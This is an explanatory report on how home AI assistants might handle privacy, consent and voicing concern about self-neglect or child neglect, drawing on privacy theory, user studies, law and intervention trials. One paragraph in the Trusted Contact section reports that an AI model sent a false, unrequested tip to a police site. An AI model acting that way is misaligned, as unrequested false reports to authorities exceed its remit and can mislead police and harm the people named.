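The doctor is the least obvious case, because doctors need to know whether patients take their medicine. But patients normally decide what to tell them. Nissenbaum argues that a norm should also serve the purpose of its setting, and that patients who worry about where their information will go may lie to doctors or avoid them. If Ruth found out that her speaker was reporting to the surgery, she might turn off the reminders. The same reasoning can support sharing against a patient's wishes, for example to stop an infectious disease, but Ruth's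 blood pressure endangers nobody else.

The row for the maker depends on how the company uses information it already holds, and *use* is not one of the five features. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add it as a sixth, and she writes in her 2019 article that she is increasingly sympathetic to the idea.

Inference also complicates privacy. If a motion sensor shows that nobody has gone near the pillbox, software may infer that Ruth has missed her tablets, and then that she may have dementia. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which each level feeds on the one below, and asks whether the norms for the lower level are enough for the higher one. They are not enough here, because Ruth may have agreed to a sensor that turns on the hall light without agreeing to a guess about her memory. The raw signal is even harder to govern, because a pulse from a motion detector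 means nothing by itself and people have no norms about it.

The theory also starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, but there are none yet for home assistants. Nissenbaum argues that a new flow can be judged directly by the interests it affects, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. People using these criteria can still disagree about, for example, how much a daughter's peace of mind should count. Another approach is to ask people which flows they find acceptable. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) combined the five features into 3,840 possible flows from household devices and turned them into survey questions.

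### When a remark to Ruth is itself a breach

A visitor who overhears the assistant learns about Ruth's health without her consent, even if nobody intended it. An assistant that relies on sensors to check for visitors may miss someone sitting quietly, so a message on Ruth's own phone is safer than speech. If the assistant announces the message aloud, "You have a message" keeps the subject private, while "I have a private message about your health" reveals it to anyone listening.

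A remark that only Ruth hears can still trouble her by showing how closely the device watches her. Nissenbaum points out that a video camera removes reciprocity, because the people it films can't see who is watching them. The assistant restores a little reciprocity by speaking. If Ruth is shocked to learn that the device tracks her pillbox, the breach probably happened earlier, when it began tracking without her real agreement, and silence would only have hidden that from her.

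The maker should therefore show Ruth what the device tracks before it first raises a concern, and keep showing her afterwards. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that consent in home care is rarely a one-time event, because people's cognition changes, care staff rotate and relatives visit. It recommends visible, reversible settings and no hidden sensing.

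### What older people and carers say they want

People seem somewhat more comfortable with an assistant using information about them than with it passing that information on. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults talked to an AI care assistant at home over three days. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average comfort was 5.50 for the assistant itself using their data, 5.28 for sharing it with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing it with care partners, such as relatives.

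These gaps are small, and Viranda and colleagues warn that they do not show greater trust in AI than in people. The participants were also fairly used to technology and mostly had good everyday cognition. Comfort also varied with the type of information, averaging 5.89 for demographic details, 4.90 for voice recordings and 4.59 for personal memories. Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions that users can revise, so that someone could let an assistant use their sleep data but keep it out of summaries for relatives.

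Letting people decide on each disclosure may matter more than explaining it to them. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 adults four short videos in which a robot shared data from a person's activity tracker with a human coach. The data included a guess that the person had been intimate with someone. In two videos, the robot first asked permission to share. Viewers rated its handling of privacy at 4.17 and 4.75 out of 7 in those videos, and at 2.77 and 2.94 in the other two. When the robot didn't ask permission, explaining more about the data made little difference.

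About half the viewers wanted the robot to ask only beforehand, when they were alone with it, and nearly all the rest wanted it to ask both beforehand and at the time. Nilgar and colleagues used only four combinations of three factors, so they could not fully separate the effects of explanation and proactive behaviour. The viewers, whose average age was 43, were also imagining themselves in someone else's position.

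People can feel differently about sharing once it starts than they said they would. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) interviewed two older adults and 12 relatives of older people about daily AI summaries of an older person's activity. Most of the relatives wanted more detail, and neither older adult could think of anything to hold back. The researchers then ran the system for three months with a healthy 81-year-old woman and her son, who lived 20 minutes away. The system used data from her watch and 33 sensors in her flat. She had about an hour each morning to delete sentences or block the whole summary before it went to him.

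She deleted only ten sentences in three months, but the summaries bothered her in unexpected ways. One described her as "mostly sedentary". She confirmed that every statement in it was accurate, but together they made her look housebound because nearly all the sensors were indoors and barely registered her dog walks. She worried that notes about her heart rate would alarm her son, but he was relaxed about them. After the researchers gave the software more information about her routine, it reported a nap on an afternoon when she had been at the doctor's. She messaged her son that perhaps the summary should say only that she had woken up alive.

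Li and colleagues deliberately chose a low-conflict family with few care needs, and both participants wanted to continue afterwards. A study of one pair cannot show how common these worries are, but a summary of Ruth's missed meals would give her niece far more to misread.

Carers and the people they care for can also want different things from an assistant. For *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, Singh and Martin-Hammond held eight workshops in early 2024 with three older adults and six family carers, who designed imaginary assistants and then criticised them. The carers' priorities included proactive help and persuading older people to accept care; one carer imagined a video of Harrison Ford reassuring people about adult nappies. The older adults' main priorities were quick access to information and emotional connection. Both groups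 worried about privacy, and one carer suggested that the assistant should respond only to authorised voices.

The study sampled very few people, all already interested in such technology, but it illustrates the danger of designing for whoever buys the device. An assistant built to a carer's wishes might press Ruth to accept help and tell the carer when she refused. Older adults in research cited by *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) suggested a stricter rule, that an assistant should share information only with those who need to know.

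Consent can also be doubtful when a relative asks for it. The journalist Steven Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi, a device that records coughs, toilet flushes and bits of private conversation. In *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026), Blum asks for his father's consent but wonders whether a man of that age can grasp what he is agreeing to. Age alone is a poor reason to doubt his understanding, because few people of any age could predict what software will infer from a year of these recordings.

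None of these studies tested what people want an assistant to do about serious self-neglect. They support letting Ruth choose who is told and what types of information each person gets, and letting her see a message before it goes out, but they don't justify assuming that she shares the average participant's preferences.

### Rules that bind the makers

In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default. When parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it allegedly failed to remove all the written transcripts. Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and delete certain data, including inactive child accounts.

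In the second case, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's camera company, had given employees and contractors far too much access to customers' videos. It said one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and that poor security had let hackers take over accounts and cameras. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, introduce a privacy and security programme, and delete videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully, along with the software models built from them.

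In 2024 the FTC sent more than $5.6 million of this money to Ring customers. The agency has since tightened its children's privacy rule, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Covered companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and the rule's definition of personal information now includes voiceprints. The rule covers only children under 13, so Daniel's children should benefit but Ruth will not.

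Amazon has made it harder to keep voice recordings inside the home. Until 28 March 2025, American owners of three Echo models could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device turn speech into text itself and send only the text to Amazon. The company ended the option because its new generative AI features rely on cloud computing, and said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. People can still tell Amazon not to save recordings, but the device sends it the audio either way.

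American health privacy law protects Ruth less than she might expect. The main federal law, HIPAA, covers health-care providers, health insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that sells speakers. Some state laws cover more. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, protects health information even when a company infers it from other data, and requires a signed authorisation before the company can sell it. In Washington, the insurer in the table could not buy a list of people who had stopped taking their tablets unless each person on it had signed an authorisation.

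European law goes further, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process data that reveal a person's health unless an exception applies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even when the medicines need no prescription and the customer might be buying for somebody else. By the same logic, a record that Ruth has left her blood-pressure tablets untouched is almost certainly health data, and an inference that she is neglecting herself very probably is too.

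A home assistant would usually rely on the exception for explicit consent. Another exception permits processing to protect someone's *vital interests*, which essentially means their life, but for health data it applies only if the person concerned is physically or legally unable to consent. It could cover calling an ambulance if Ruth were unconscious, but she was awake and competent and had refused, so it would not cover messaging her daughter.

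The GDPR does not apply to purely household activities, so it may not restrict what the daughter does with a camera summary, but it does restrict the company that produces the summary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the regulation, including the rules on sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite efforts to remove it. That change would be little help to a company whose product is designed to infer people's health.

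British law, which is based on the GDPR, has a further exception for protecting children and adults at risk from neglect or harm. It can allow a company to use health data without consent if asking for consent would undermine the protection and there is a substantial public interest. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also added safeguarding to the recognised grounds for using ordinary personal data. A maker could more easily rely on these provisions to report serious danger to Daniel's children than to report Ruth. The provisions permit disclosure in some cases but do not create the reporting duties discussed earlier.

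### When the police want the recordings

A record that an assistant keeps to help someone can later become evidence against them. American police generally need a warrant to obtain recordings from a company. In 2015, a man died at a house in Arkansas, and the owner became a suspect. Amazon resisted a warrant for recordings from the owner's Echo and handed them over only when the owner agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

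Federal law also lets companies give customers' communications to the authorities without a warrant if they believe in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. Ring told a US senator in 2022 that it had done so 11 times that year. In January 2024 it closed a tool that let police request footage from residents through its app, then introduced a similar one, Community Requests, in 2025. Camera owners can refuse these requests.

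A log of missed suppers might help Daniel see that he has a problem, but a prosecutor could also seek it, or the children's mother in a custody dispute. The maker therefore has a reason to delete records quickly, but noticing a gradual decline requires months of them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep weekly counts of meals on the device and discard the sound and video used to make them. The log would then contain much less about what else Daniel's family did.

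### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets adults agree in advance to have a trusted contact told if they seem at risk of harming themselves.

1. An adult user nominates one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and must accept it within a week. If they decline, the user can nominate someone else.
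3. Automated systems look for discussion of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers find a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks them to check in, and links to advice on sensitive conversations. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

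The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI does not describe a way for the user to stop a particular alert once the review has begun.

This design is careful by the standards of contextual integrity, because the user has chosen the recipient, the recipient has agreed, and the message contains little more than a reason to call. Human review reduces mistaken alerts, but it also adds recipients, because strangers at OpenAI look into a very private situation. With a home assistant, strangers could end up watching video of Ruth's bedroom, which is uncomfortably close to what went wrong at Ring. Reviewers should therefore see dates and counts wherever possible, and no footage.

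The case for some kind of check is still strong, especially for reports that nobody has requested. In July 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

### Adapting it to slow decline

ChatGPT's feature responds to something the user has written, but Ruth may never mention her tablets. Software would have to infer the problem from signs such as unanswered reminders, and reviewers looking at a list of them would have little more to base a judgment on. In the earlier worked example, a message to Ruth's niece after two linked warning signs would be mistaken almost two thirds of the time.

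Ruth can check the assistant's inference better than any reviewer, so the assistant should ask her first, wait several days, ask once more, and only then consider telling her niece. Acting within an hour is a sensible target when someone may be suicidal. With slow decline, waiting a few days usually does little harm and gives Ruth time to explain or to ring her niece herself. Some medicines are dangerous to miss even briefly, so she and her pharmacist might agree on a shorter wait for those.

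The system also needs a rule for when Ruth doesn't answer. In Li and colleagues' study, the summary went to the son unless his mother stopped it. Silence from Ruth could mean that she is away, annoyed or too confused to reply, so she should choose the rule when she nominates her niece. She might want the assistant to send the message if she has clearly been at home for three days and hasn't answered either question. If she replies that she doesn't want her niece to know, the assistant should not send it.

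The message should include less detail than the assistant's evidence supports. "Ruth might be glad of a call this week. This is not an emergency" gives the niece enough to act on. A list of missed doses could lead her to draw conclusions before hearing from Ruth. The woman in Li and colleagues' study found that even accurate details could misrepresent her.

A crisis may pass within days, but decline can last for years, so alerts about it could gradually become regular reports. Ruth's permission should cover one message about each new problem, not ongoing updates. The assistant should ask her every year whether she still wants the same contact, since people move away and fall out. If she removes her niece as her contact, the change should take effect at once, because a contact could be exploiting her financially.

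### More than one person in the home

A ChatGPT account usually contains one person's conversations, but a kitchen assistant hears everyone in the home. Each adult there, like Walter, therefore needs their own trusted contact, in settings that the account holder cannot read or change. If the assistant may alert that contact, it should warn the adult on their own phone, because a shared speaker or household app would reveal the warning to everyone else.

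If Ruth took in a lodger and the assistant couldn't tell whose pillbox was untouched, it should not alert anyone's contact. A message about Ruth should also leave out the lodger, who never agreed to share information with Ruth's niece.

Some people will choose a contact under pressure. A controlling husband could insist that his wife nominate him, and would then hear from the assistant whenever she was struggling. It would help if the assistant asked her to confirm the choice when she was alone, and let her remove him without notifying him. But if he also controls her phone, both safeguards may fail.

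### Smart speakers and partner violence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, with Mark Andrejevic and Bridget Harris, has examined proposals to use smart speakers against violence between partners. They call this embracing "Big Sister" because it is surveillance in the name of care. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in three women experience physical or sexual violence in their lifetime, most of it from a partner. Much of it happens at home, where no one who might help can see it.

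Smart speakers can already respond to some explicit calls for help. Sparrow, Andrejevic and Harris think that software could also learn to recognise many assaults from screams, thuds or breaking glass, and threats from their wording. More speculatively, it might detect emotional abuse, or find patterns in household sound that predict violence but that people would miss. The speaker could then call the police, alert social services, save a recording as evidence, or privately warn the woman at risk.

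They argue that the initial case against developing such systems is strong. Men tend to buy and set up smart speakers, so the woman most at risk may have no control over the settings, and abusers already use these devices to spy on their partners. A false alarm could bring police to the door and make a violent man angrier. Police visits pose extra risks to some minority groups, including First Nations women, who are more likely to lose their children after contact with the authorities.

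Their other objections concern society as a whole. Governments might treat speakers as a substitute for refuges, money and other support that lets women leave. People might blame a victim for not having installed one. Relying on a machine to identify abuse could imply that a woman's own account isn't good enough. A device would have to listen to everything to detect violence, which would give companies a permanent presence in private life.

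The argument changes if somebody builds a system that works, because one woman's decision to use it would hardly affect how governments fund refuges but might save her life. A manufacturer whose speaker could reliably detect an assault in progress would be morally obliged to have it call the police rather than stand by. Sparrow, Andrejevic and Harris advise opponents to resist the technology before it exists, because afterwards each decision to use it may be right even if everyone would have been better off without it.

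They also expect makers to face pressure to act on weaker and weaker signs. After a murder, makers would struggle to defend having ignored a raised risk. But if the police intervene before anything happens, nobody may know whether the warning was false. Makers could be obliged to run a system that produces so many alerts that people stop trusting it.

Supporters have good replies, several of which the three authors acknowledge. Most of the social harms are avoidable. A government can both fund refuges and permit detection, and the law can restrict what companies do with recordings. Police visits also carry dangers when a neighbour calls, and a system that only warned the woman would mostly avoid them. Supporters can add that abusers already misuse smart speakers, so refusing to develop a protective use leaves women exposed to the devices' risks without that benefit.

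These replies are strongest for a feature that a woman controls, such as a secret phrase that calls for help. They are weaker for software that listens for abuse by default, because they depend on governments and companies behaving well for years after the microphones are in place. The distinction between building and using has also become less clear. Google's cameras already describe screaming and crying, and they show those descriptions to whoever administers the account, who in a violent home may be the abuser.

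The argument applies less strongly to Ruth. She controls her own devices, and an assistant that notices her missed tablets can ask her about them without anyone else finding out. If Daniel frightens his children, his household is the closest to the one Sparrow, Andrejevic and Harris describe. A system that listened for fear in the children's voices would probably report to him first, so a maker should not build one until it has decided who else would receive the reports.

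## Whether raising a concern helps, and how to word it

No published trial appears to have tested whether people who neglect themselves or their dependents do better when a home assistant voices concern. Yi, Chehab and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to Address or Prevent Self-Neglect among Older Adults*, searched six databases and found only 20 suitable articles, some of them case studies or purely conceptual. The approaches they list include case management, psychosocial support and help with nutrition, but none that use devices. No approach stood out as best. In the study that put sensors in 48 homes in the north-western United States, nurses and health workers spoke with residents, rather than the devices doing so.

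The closest evidence comes from studies of professionals who raise similar subjects and of devices that talk about milder ones. Almost everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, so they were probably more receptive than someone whose home assistant raises a concern unprompted.

### Help for people at risk of self-neglect

In the closest randomised trial, researchers assigned 19 primary care clinics in Texas either to continue as usual or to offer case management, in which a social worker finds out what someone needs and helps them get it. *Findings from an Innovative Prevention Intervention for Self-Neglect in Primary Care* (Reynolds and Ejaz, 2024) reports that all 477 patients had a risk factor such as depression, dementia or difficulty with daily tasks. Social workers visited the 285 patients in the intervention group at home and supported them for four months.

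On their visits, the social workers found little neglect but identified 823 needs, most often for food or changes to the home. Patients got help with about 65% of these needs, but Reynolds and Ejaz give no equivalent figure for the control group, so this doesn't show how much the programme added. Among patients who had more trouble with daily tasks, depression scores rose less in those who received case management than in the control group.

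The programme also led to more disclosure. Over 12 months, adult protective services received reports about 24 people in the intervention group (8%) and eight in the control group (4%). The project's own social workers reported nine people, which accounts for part of the difference. An assistant that spoke only to Ruth would not have this effect, but one with a duty to report might.

Ejaz and Reynolds (2024), in *Lessons Learned from a Five-Year Study on Preventing Self-Neglect*, recall that they had to soften the term "self-neglect" when recruiting patients. Only about 30% of the people they approached took part, although the project paid $25 to $35 per interview, and some participants later refused services. In an early report, *Evaluating an Intervention to Prevent Self-Neglect in Vulnerable Adult Healthcare Patients*, Rose, Ejaz and colleagues (2019) counted 61% of the patients they visited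 as having concerns related to self-neglect, but Ejaz and Reynolds later concluded that the patients generally were not neglecting themselves.

Some people with confirmed self-neglect accept help. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* describes a clinical trial with 94 possible participants, of whom 59 agreed to join and 35 finished. *Meeting Needs* (Tuft, Ejaz and Reynolds, 2024) reports on 45 people in Oklahoma who had recently been reported for self-neglect. Only 24% screened positive for it, but 76% said they needed help with something, most often home repairs. An offer to find a plumber might therefore be better received than a remark about how someone is living.

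### Telecare and reminders

Telecare connects sensors in the home, such as fall detectors, to a centre where staff respond to alarms. Researchers tested it in England in the Whole System Demonstrator, a trial that randomised general practices and followed 2,600 people with social care needs for a year. Adam Steventon and colleagues reported in 2013 that 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the control group went into hospital, a difference that could be due to chance. A related analysis found small benefits for some aspects of wellbeing.

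These results are a reason not to assume that people do better once a device detects their problems. But telecare mostly dealt with emergencies, and its staff did not call people to ask about signs of declining self-care, such as no longer cooking.

The closest evidence on Ruth's tablets is about reminders. In 2017 Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues published a trial of more than 53,000 people who had not been taking their medicines reliably. The researchers posted some of them a pillbox, a bottle cap with a timer, or a strip of switches for marking off doses, but none of these devices improved reliability. Text messages have done better. In 2016 Jay Thakkar and colleagues combined 16 trials and estimated that texts would raise the share of people who take their medicine reliably from 50% to about 68%, although most of the trials were short and relied on people's own accounts.

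Ruth already gets reminders and doesn't answer them, so another one is unlikely to help much. The assistant would have to add something, such as telling her that she has missed several doses or asking why.

### Brief advice about drinking

Doctors and nurses often raise drinking with patients who came about something else, so research on alcohol advice is the best guide to advising people who haven't asked. *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations*, a Cochrane review, covers 69 trials of conversations that lasted less than an hour in total. *Brief Interventions in Primary Care* (Beyer, Lynch and Kaner, 2018) compares that review's results with those of a second Cochrane review, on digital advice. *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care* (Oldham, Beard and colleagues, 2024) tested an app, and *Contrasting a Mobile App With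 a Conversational Chatbot for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (Dulin, Mertz and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot that checked in with people every day.

| Type of advice | Size of the evidence | Drinking compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| From a doctor or nurse | 34 trials, 15,197 people | 20 g of alcohol a week less after a year |
| Digital | 42 trials | 23 g a week less at the longest follow-up |
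| Drink Less app | One trial, 5,602 people | 8 g a week less after six months, not statistically significant |
| Chatbot with daily check-ins | One trial, 150 people | No significant difference after 12 weeks |

Twenty grams is about a pint of beer, and people in the control groups drank almost 240 g a week. Advice from a doctor or nurse also reduced drinking days by about one every eight weeks (0.13 a week). If Daniel responded like the average patient, his children would hardly notice the change. If he is dependent on alcohol, he needs more intensive treatment than brief advice.

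The app results are less certain than the table suggests. In their main analysis, Oldham and colleagues assumed that anyone who didn't reply at six months was still drinking as much as at the start. A different method of handling the missing replies gave a statistically significant reduction of 16 g. However, everyone in the app and chatbot trials already wanted to drink less, and Daniel hasn't said he does.

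People in the control groups often cut down on drinking too. Beyer and colleagues point out that asking people about their drinking may change it. If so, these trials underestimate the effect of asking. But people may also join a trial when they are drinking unusually heavily and then return to their usual level without help.

Longer conversations seem to add little. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a British trial on risky drinking with more than 3,500 patients in 29 practices. All got simple feedback and a leaflet. Some also got five minutes of structured advice, and others got the advice followed by 20 minutes of *motivational interviewing*, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people were still drinking at risky levels. Because every patient got the feedback and leaflet,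 the trial can't show whether those helped.

Results from the chatbot studies are mixed. In Dulin and colleagues' trial, people used the chatbot for an average of 27 days and an app with similar content for 51, but the chatbot group became more ready to change. *A Narrative Review of Alcohol Prevention Interventions Among Older Adults* describes a comparison of the same two tools in which older adults used them twice as often as younger adults for a similar reduction. All 13 of the experiments and similar studies in *A systematic review of chatbot-assisted interventions for substance use* reported some significant effect. That record is suspicious because researchers may not have published failures. Some of the results also concern confidence or intentions instead of behaviour.

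A scripted virtual therapist also had limited success with people in hospital for alcohol use disorder. In *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), about half of 93 patients had ten sessions with it. Their cravings increased less than the other patients' after they went home, but three months later they were just as likely to have relapsed.

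### Home visits to parents

SafeCare is an American programme for parents who have neglected their children or might do so. A trained visitor comes to the home over several months, and parents practise keeping it safe, looking after a sick child and managing daily routines. In 2012 Mark Chaffin and colleagues published a trial of 2,175 Oklahoma parents already known to child protection services. Over about six years, parents who received SafeCare had fewer new reports than parents who received other home-based services.

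Home visits don't always reduce neglect. A long-term follow-up of English teenage mothers visited by nurses found no clear reduction in maltreatment. Even the successful programme involved months of practice with a person in the room, so it is little evidence that a remark from the assistant would change how Daniel looks after his children. It does suggest that the assistant could usefully help him find a similar programme.

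### Companion devices for older people

The devices most like a talkative home assistant are companions for people who live alone. One of them, ElliQ, is a lamp-shaped table-top robot from Intuition Robotics that starts conversations several times a day. The most impressive figures come from *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), a paper written partly by company staff. It reports that 80% of 173 users felt less lonely with the robot around and 74% thought their quality of life was better or very much better.

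That survey had no control group. It included only people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 38% of those approached did not respond. ElliQ itself asked the questions. Broadbent and colleagues cite a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, a figure from New York's Office for the Aging, which supplied the robots. That figure may be the share of users who felt less lonely. Broadbent and colleagues accept that ElliQ needs randomised trials.

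At least one such trial has been completed, according to a trial registry. Baycrest, a Canadian centre for the care of older people, ran a randomised study of ElliQ, but its results don't seem to have been published. In October, UTMB (2026), a university health centre in Texas, was still recruiting older people for another study.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), a study by researchers at a public institute in Tokyo, found a more modest benefit from a different robot. The researchers recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone, and gave about half of them a talking robot for four weeks. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, less than the 7-point difference that the researchers considered meaningful and had planned the trial around. Trained staff helped write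 the robot's replies, so participants were partly talking to people. The robot reminded participants about medicine and meals, but the trial did not measure whether they took the medicine or ate the meals.

*The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a University of Nebraska-Lincoln study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received an Amazon Echo. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and more among those whose Echo had a screen for video calls. One man used his to call his niece, which may have helped him more than talking to the device.

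*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* found both positive and null results for companion robots. Even the positive results are about companionship, which people can welcome more easily than a remark about missed meals. Overall, the evidence supports expecting little from a single remark. If remarks usually change nothing, their average benefit is small, so the assistant should be surer of a problem before it speaks.

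### How concern can backfire

*Psychological reactance* is the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away a choice. The psychologist Jack Brehm described it in 1966, and Anderson and colleagues cite his work to warn that heavy-handed guidance from AI can provoke it. A person may reject advice they would otherwise have taken, or do more of whatever the speaker criticised.

In 2011 Maaike Roubroeks, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden tested how people respond to mild and forceful advice on saving energy. They presented the advice as plain text, with a picture of a robot, or with a film of the robot. Forceful language provoked more reactance, or resistance to being pressured, and a more lifelike adviser tended to increase it. This complicates manufacturers' efforts to make home assistants sound more human.

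Confrontation may also do harm in counselling. In a 1993 study of 42 problem drinkers, William Miller and colleagues reported that the more a therapist had confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. Clients who were determined to keep drinking may have provoked the confrontation, so the study doesn't prove that confrontation made them drink more. It is still a good reason not to have an assistant argue with Daniel.

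Older people have complained about devices that start conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found such robots rude, intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. An, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, reviewed 72 papers and found mostly low acceptance, partly for the same reason. The older people in those papers wanted full control over the device.

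Raising a concern may also shame the user into hiding the problem. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues surveyed more than 4,500 American adults online in 2018. Most admitted to having kept relevant information from a doctor or nurse, and their most common reason was that they didn't want to be judged or lectured. Daniel could hide his drinking from a camera even more easily, by taking the bottle upstairs. The assistant might then record an improvement even though he was drinking as much as before.

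People can also refuse the equipment. Caroline Sanders and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had declined to join the Whole System Demonstrator or had left it. Some saw the devices as a threat to their independence and to their view of themselves as people who coped. Ruth could feel the same threat if the assistant said she seemed to be struggling.

Repeated alerts lose their effect because people stop listening to them. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied reminders that appeared on doctors' computers during appointments. Each additional reminder in an appointment made the doctor about 30% less likely to accept one. Doctors get far more alerts than Ruth does, so the figure does not apply directly to her, but she has already stopped answering one set of reminders.

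Researchers have rarely looked for harm. Only five of the 69 trials in the Cochrane review of advice from doctors and nurses reported on adverse effects, and one of those found that advice increased binge drinking among women. Fewer than 0.1% of the people who answered Oldham and colleagues' surveys reported harm linked to the trial. But they had chosen to take part, and people download the app because they want to drink less, so the result is weak evidence of how people react to criticism they didn't ask for.

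### Choosing the moment and the words

In a 2020 study of when a smart speaker should start a conversation, Narae Cha and colleagues put speakers in shared student rooms for a week and had them ask at various times whether it was a good moment to talk. The answers depended on how busy the students were, their mood, whether they were on their way in or out, and who else was there. An assistant should therefore wait until the person is alone and unoccupied. The advice to wait until Daniel is sober is based on judgement rather than this study.

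The remark should begin with what the device observed. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar, 2026) distinguishes between what a sensor measures, what software infers and what the user takes it to mean. It suggests asking someone who has moved less than usual, "Was there something that made activity harder today?" This advice is design judgement, and the paper reports no trial of it. The British drinking trial gives it limited support, because simple feedback did about as well as longer counselling. The Texas recruiters' experience is a reason to avoid the word "neglect".

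Kaur and colleagues recommend that a proactive system explain "why now". Ruth's assistant might say that this is the third week with several unanswered reminders. It should also admit what it can't tell, both to be honest and to make it easier for her to correct a mistake.

Asking before advising has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In the Cochrane trials, simple advice reduced drinking by 33 g of alcohol a week and counselling by only 0.2 g. But Beyer and colleagues warn that the counselling trials were more recent, and that recent trials generally find smaller effects. The better reason to ask is that Ruth may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that her doctor has taken her off the tablets.

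If the person wants help, the assistant should offer one specific thing. Beyer and colleagues report that digital advice tended to work better when it suggested something to do instead of drinking and came from a credible source. Advice from doctors and nurses worked better when it encouraged people to record when they were most likely to drink heavily. These comparisons are between trials, so other differences between the trials could explain the results. Based on these findings, the assistant might offer to help Daniel keep a private note of difficult evenings.

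Brief interventions usually offer a menu of options, but offering only one here is a judgement about what works in speech. People can look over a printed list, but if an assistant reads out six services, they will probably lose track by the third. If they turn down the first option, the assistant can mention another.

Accepting a refusal is primarily a matter of respect, but there is evidence that it also helps. Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies in 2013 and found that people were more likely to agree to a request when they were also told they were free to refuse. Most of those requests were small favours. The assistant should tell users they are free to refuse only if that is true. If it tells Ruth that the decision is hers and then asks again at lunch, she will have good reason not to believe it next time.

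No trial shows how long to wait before raising a concern again, so this is a matter of judgement. The assistant should have a rule before it first speaks, or each new missed dose will look like a reason for another remark. For Ruth, it could follow the limits already suggested, asking once more if she hasn't answered after several days, and not asking again after a refusal unless something important changes. If she asks for help, the assistant could check after a week whether the help worked.

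Daniel's refusal carries less weight because his children bear the consequences. The assistant could bring up supper again if the children miss another one, but at most once a day and never in the middle of an argument. Ideally, both users would see these rules during set-up and be able to adjust them, though Daniel should not be able to turn off warnings about immediate danger to the children.

### What the assistant might say

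These remarks assume that Ruth is alone in her kitchen and that nothing suggests Daniel would take his anger out on the children. The assistant makes the better remark to Daniel at four in the afternoon, when he is sober and the children are out of earshot, and the poor one at eight in the evening, in front of them.

| | Poor | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | "You've stopped taking your tablets and you've stopped cooking. You're not looking after yourself. You need to see your doctor. Shall I order some ready meals and let your niece know?" | "Ruth, have you got a minute? Four of your tablet reminders went unanswered this week. I can't tell whether you took the tablets, but missing several can raise your blood pressure. Has anything changed?" |
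| Daniel | "You're drinking again and the children haven't had supper. That's the third time this week. You should cut down. Here are six services near you." | "Daniel, on three evenings this week I didn't notice anyone making supper by eight. The children may have eaten somewhere I can't see. If they didn't, they may have gone to bed hungry. How have suppers been going?" |

The poor remark to Ruth treats unanswered reminders as proof that she has stopped taking her tablets. It then brings up her cooking, judges her character and gives her an order, so she has four things to object to before she can explain any of them. Offering to tell her niece could easily sound like a threat. The better version mentions only the tablets, because she set those reminders herself, and leaves her meals for another day.

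If Ruth says she keeps forgetting, the assistant could ask, "Would it help if I moved the reminder to breakfast?" If she says she would rather not discuss it, the assistant could answer, "All right. I won't bring it up again unless something important changes." She then knows what to expect, and the assistant has to keep that promise.

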